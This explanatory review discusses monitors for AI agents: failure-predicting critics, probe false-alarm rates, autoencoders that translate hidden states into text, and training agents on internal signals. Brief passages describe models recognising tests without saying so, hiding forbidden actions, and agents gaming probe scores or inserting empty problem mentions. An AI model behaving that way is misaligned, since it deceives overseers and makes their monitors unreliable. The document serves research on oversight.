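A correct alarm helps only if the agent responds well to it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict failure from an agent's run. The critic reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it raised an alarm, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, and ALFWorld is the simulated household. The ranges cover both responses, with and without an adjustment to the critic's confidence.

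| Agent | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, no critic | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

MiniMax lost more than 25 percentage points on HotpotQA. Interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed, caused nearly all the harm. After one action was undone, the agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search. This led to more alarms until the agent had used up its allowed interruptions.

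Vasudev and colleagues express the trade-off as

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

where p is the failure rate without the critic, r is the share of failing runs that the interruptions rescue, and d is the share of successful runs that they ruin. Interrupting helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial of Qwen on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for the critic to help. It failed 89% of the time, which predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. The best gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

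The critic may have been less accurate than its score of 0.94 suggests. That score pools steps from 21 test tasks, so it could partly reflect differences in task difficulty. On HotpotQA, Qwen solved 51% of the questions with the critic and 49% when the same number of interruptions came at random times, which is consistent with the critic providing little information about when to interrupt. Vasudev and colleagues estimated that even interrupting only the runs that would otherwise fail would add just 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would add 7 to 11.

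Agents also correct many errors by themselves. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on desktop and web tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, often within a few steps. In one flight search, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. An alarm when the error occurred would have been correct but perhaps unnecessary.

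The recovery rate ranged from 33% for a web agent built on GPT-5 to 66% for the best of three desktop agents. In 172 cases the agent recovered without visibly recognising the error. A useful alarm would therefore have to predict whether the agent will recover as well as detect errors. Duan and colleagues trained a predictor for this, using the task, recent steps and screenshots. It achieved a relative improvement of about 9% over the best existing method.

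The right response also depends on why a run is failing. Another attempt may help if the run was unlucky, but a task beyond the model's ability may need a stronger model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts. If a folder has moved, the agent needs to look for its new location, so neither a retry nor a stronger model is obviously the right response.

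### How false alarms add up

Real changes are rare in most runs, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe checks every step and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary steps. If those alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in an ordinary run of 40 steps is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Suppose that one step in 200 brings a real change, and that the probe catches 90% of these changes but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other steps. Over 10,000 steps, it would catch 45 of the 50 changes and raise about 498 false alarms. Only 45 of its 543 alarms, or about 8%, would be correct.

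For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% per step. An ordinary run of 40 steps would then have a 17% chance of a false alarm. Existing probes have much higher false-alarm rates. When Yeats and colleagues set their tool-call probes to catch 90% of errors, even the probes on the largest models wrongly flagged about 34% of correct calls. At that rate, and with changes as rare as in this example, about 1% of alarms would be true.

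The 87% figure assumes that false alarms are independent, but they may cluster in a few odd runs. The 8% figure doesn't depend on this assumption. Successive hidden states share most of their context, so a probe that is wrong at one step is likely to be wrong at the next. Requiring two alarms in a row would therefore reduce false alarms less than it would if successive errors were independent.

Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how disruptive the response to an alarm is. It would be far too low to justify abandoning a run or undoing an action, but it might be enough to justify a quick check by the surrounding program, such as listing the parent folder and comparing it with an earlier listing. The program would warn the agent only if it found a difference, which would avoid much of the disruption that Vasudev and colleagues observed. This works only for changes that a program can check,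 and developers could also detect those without the probe by running the check at regular intervals.

### Translating hidden states into text

A probe returns a single number, so an agent can't tell from it what has changed. A description such as "the files should be here" would be more useful.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to produce such descriptions. One copy, V, receives a hidden state h and writes a text about it. The other, R, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the hidden state:

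h → V → text → R → h′

Training rewards the pair for making h′ close to h. If the text leaves out something important, R can't restore it, so training pushes V to include it. This method needs no labelled errors, and researchers don't have to decide beforehand what to look for. A probe for moved folders, by contrast, would need examples of moved folders.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The texts revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not write this down, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and agents with access to the texts did better than those without.

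The weak point is that the training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. V could write something false that still helps R, for example because both have learned to use a certain phrase for a certain region of hidden states. V is also a language model, so it can write a plausible sentence even when the hidden state contains little information. If an agent reads a login page but never counts the failed attempts, as may have happened with the small model in the lockout experiment, V might still write that the account is locked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models, but explanations that are informative on average can still be wrong about the detail an agent needs.

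Describing hidden states in words also takes a lot of compute. Each description requires a model as large as the one under study to write several words about a single token's hidden state, so describing every token of a long run would take much more compute than the run itself. A developer could use a probe that needs little compute to choose a few states and translate only those, but the probe would then have to detect the change first.

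The Jacobian lens needs less computation because it uses only one matrix per layer, but it returns a list of words rather than sentences. It averages over many positions in a text, and some of these add noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar hidden states, fits a separate matrix to each group and then combines them, mostly by discarding the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary results, this version was more reliable at revealing intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. A word such as "missing" could also appear on the list because the tool's reply mentioned something similar, even if the model had not connected it with the agent's plan.

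In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says it is increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read a model's internal activity, because written reasoning may be becoming a less complete guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

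Anthropic's work in this area focuses mainly on detecting misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Detecting a moved folder may be easier, since the agent has no reason to hide the move, or harder, since the model may never have represented it. We therefore can't infer from the audits how often a translation would mention the move.

### Training the model to use its own signal

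The remaining approach is to train the model itself, which would make the outside monitor unnecessary. Developers could train it on examples in which its stated confidence matches a probe's score, or reward an agent for checking its surroundings when the score is high. The agent could then mention a problem as it reasons and look into it.

This requires a connection between the signal and the model's output, which models seem to have for only some of their internal activity. The best Claude models in Lindsey's experiment named an inserted concept only about 20% of the time, which is too low for a monitor. If an agent noticed 20% of real changes in the example above and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary steps, only 2% of its alarms would be true. In Llama 3.1 70B, the representation of surprise affected the model's predictions but did not seem to drive its reports, so training might have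 to build the connection from scratch.

The closest evidence that training can surface internal signals comes from Cheang and colleagues, who trained Llama 3 8B to refuse using labelled errors and no probe scores. The training worked well for invented answers, which probes also detect well, and poorly for errors that came from real associations. This is consistent with the idea that a model can learn to act on a distinction already clear in its hidden states. Alternatively, the model could have learned to refuse questions about obscure people, without using any information about its own answer.

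Results for agents are less encouraging, since none of Engländer and colleagues' three training methods made agents use unexpected information more often. Those methods did not use hidden states, so a reward tied to an internal signal might work better. But agents that fail to react to a file containing the whole answer may also fail to react to a faint internal signal.

The main objection is that training can make the measurement unreliable. An agent rewarded for low probe scores can change its hidden states to lower the score while making as many mistakes as before. An agent rewarded for mentioning problems may learn to write "the folder may have moved" after every short reply. Both changes would count as progress on the training measure.

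Developers could keep a separate probe out of training and check whether it still predicts errors afterwards. They could also test whether the agent's report depends on the internal signal by adding the signal to the hidden states after an ordinary reply and removing it after an anomalous one. If the report stays the same, the agent is probably responding to the wording of the reply. Responding to wording would still be useful if it helped the agent notice more changes, but it would not mean that the internal signal had become available to the agent.

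### Changing the environment during a run

The studies described here either change an agent's conditions or send it internal signals, but not both. One of Engländer and colleagues' training methods removed files partway through a task and later restored them, and *STOCKTAKE* changes demand and supplier reliability while an agent manages a business, but both measure behaviour. The monitors in *The Cognitive Companion* and *Geometry of Divergence* send an internal signal back to the agent, but they are meant to help it recover from poor reasoning on standard tasks, so better results there don't show that the agent noticed a change in its surroundings.

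An experiment could save an agent's state just before it lists a folder, then continue from that state in two copies, one with the folder where it was yesterday and one with the folder moved. Everything up to that point is identical, so a probe could not use task difficulty to tell the copies apart. Some pairs should also include folders that are empty for a good reason, because a detector that responds to every empty listing would be of little use.

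The two listings differ as text, so a probe that tells them apart proves little unless it outperforms a reader given the same transcript. The probe is most likely to do so when the earlier listing is no longer in the transcript but the agent's later plans still depend on it.

The experimenters could then give some agents the probe's alarms, others the text reader's alarms, others the same number of alarms at random times, and others none. Comparing the groups' success rates in the copies with a moved folder would show whether the alarms help, and comparing them in the unchanged copies would show how much the alarms disrupt the agents. The disruption matters more if most real runs contain no change.
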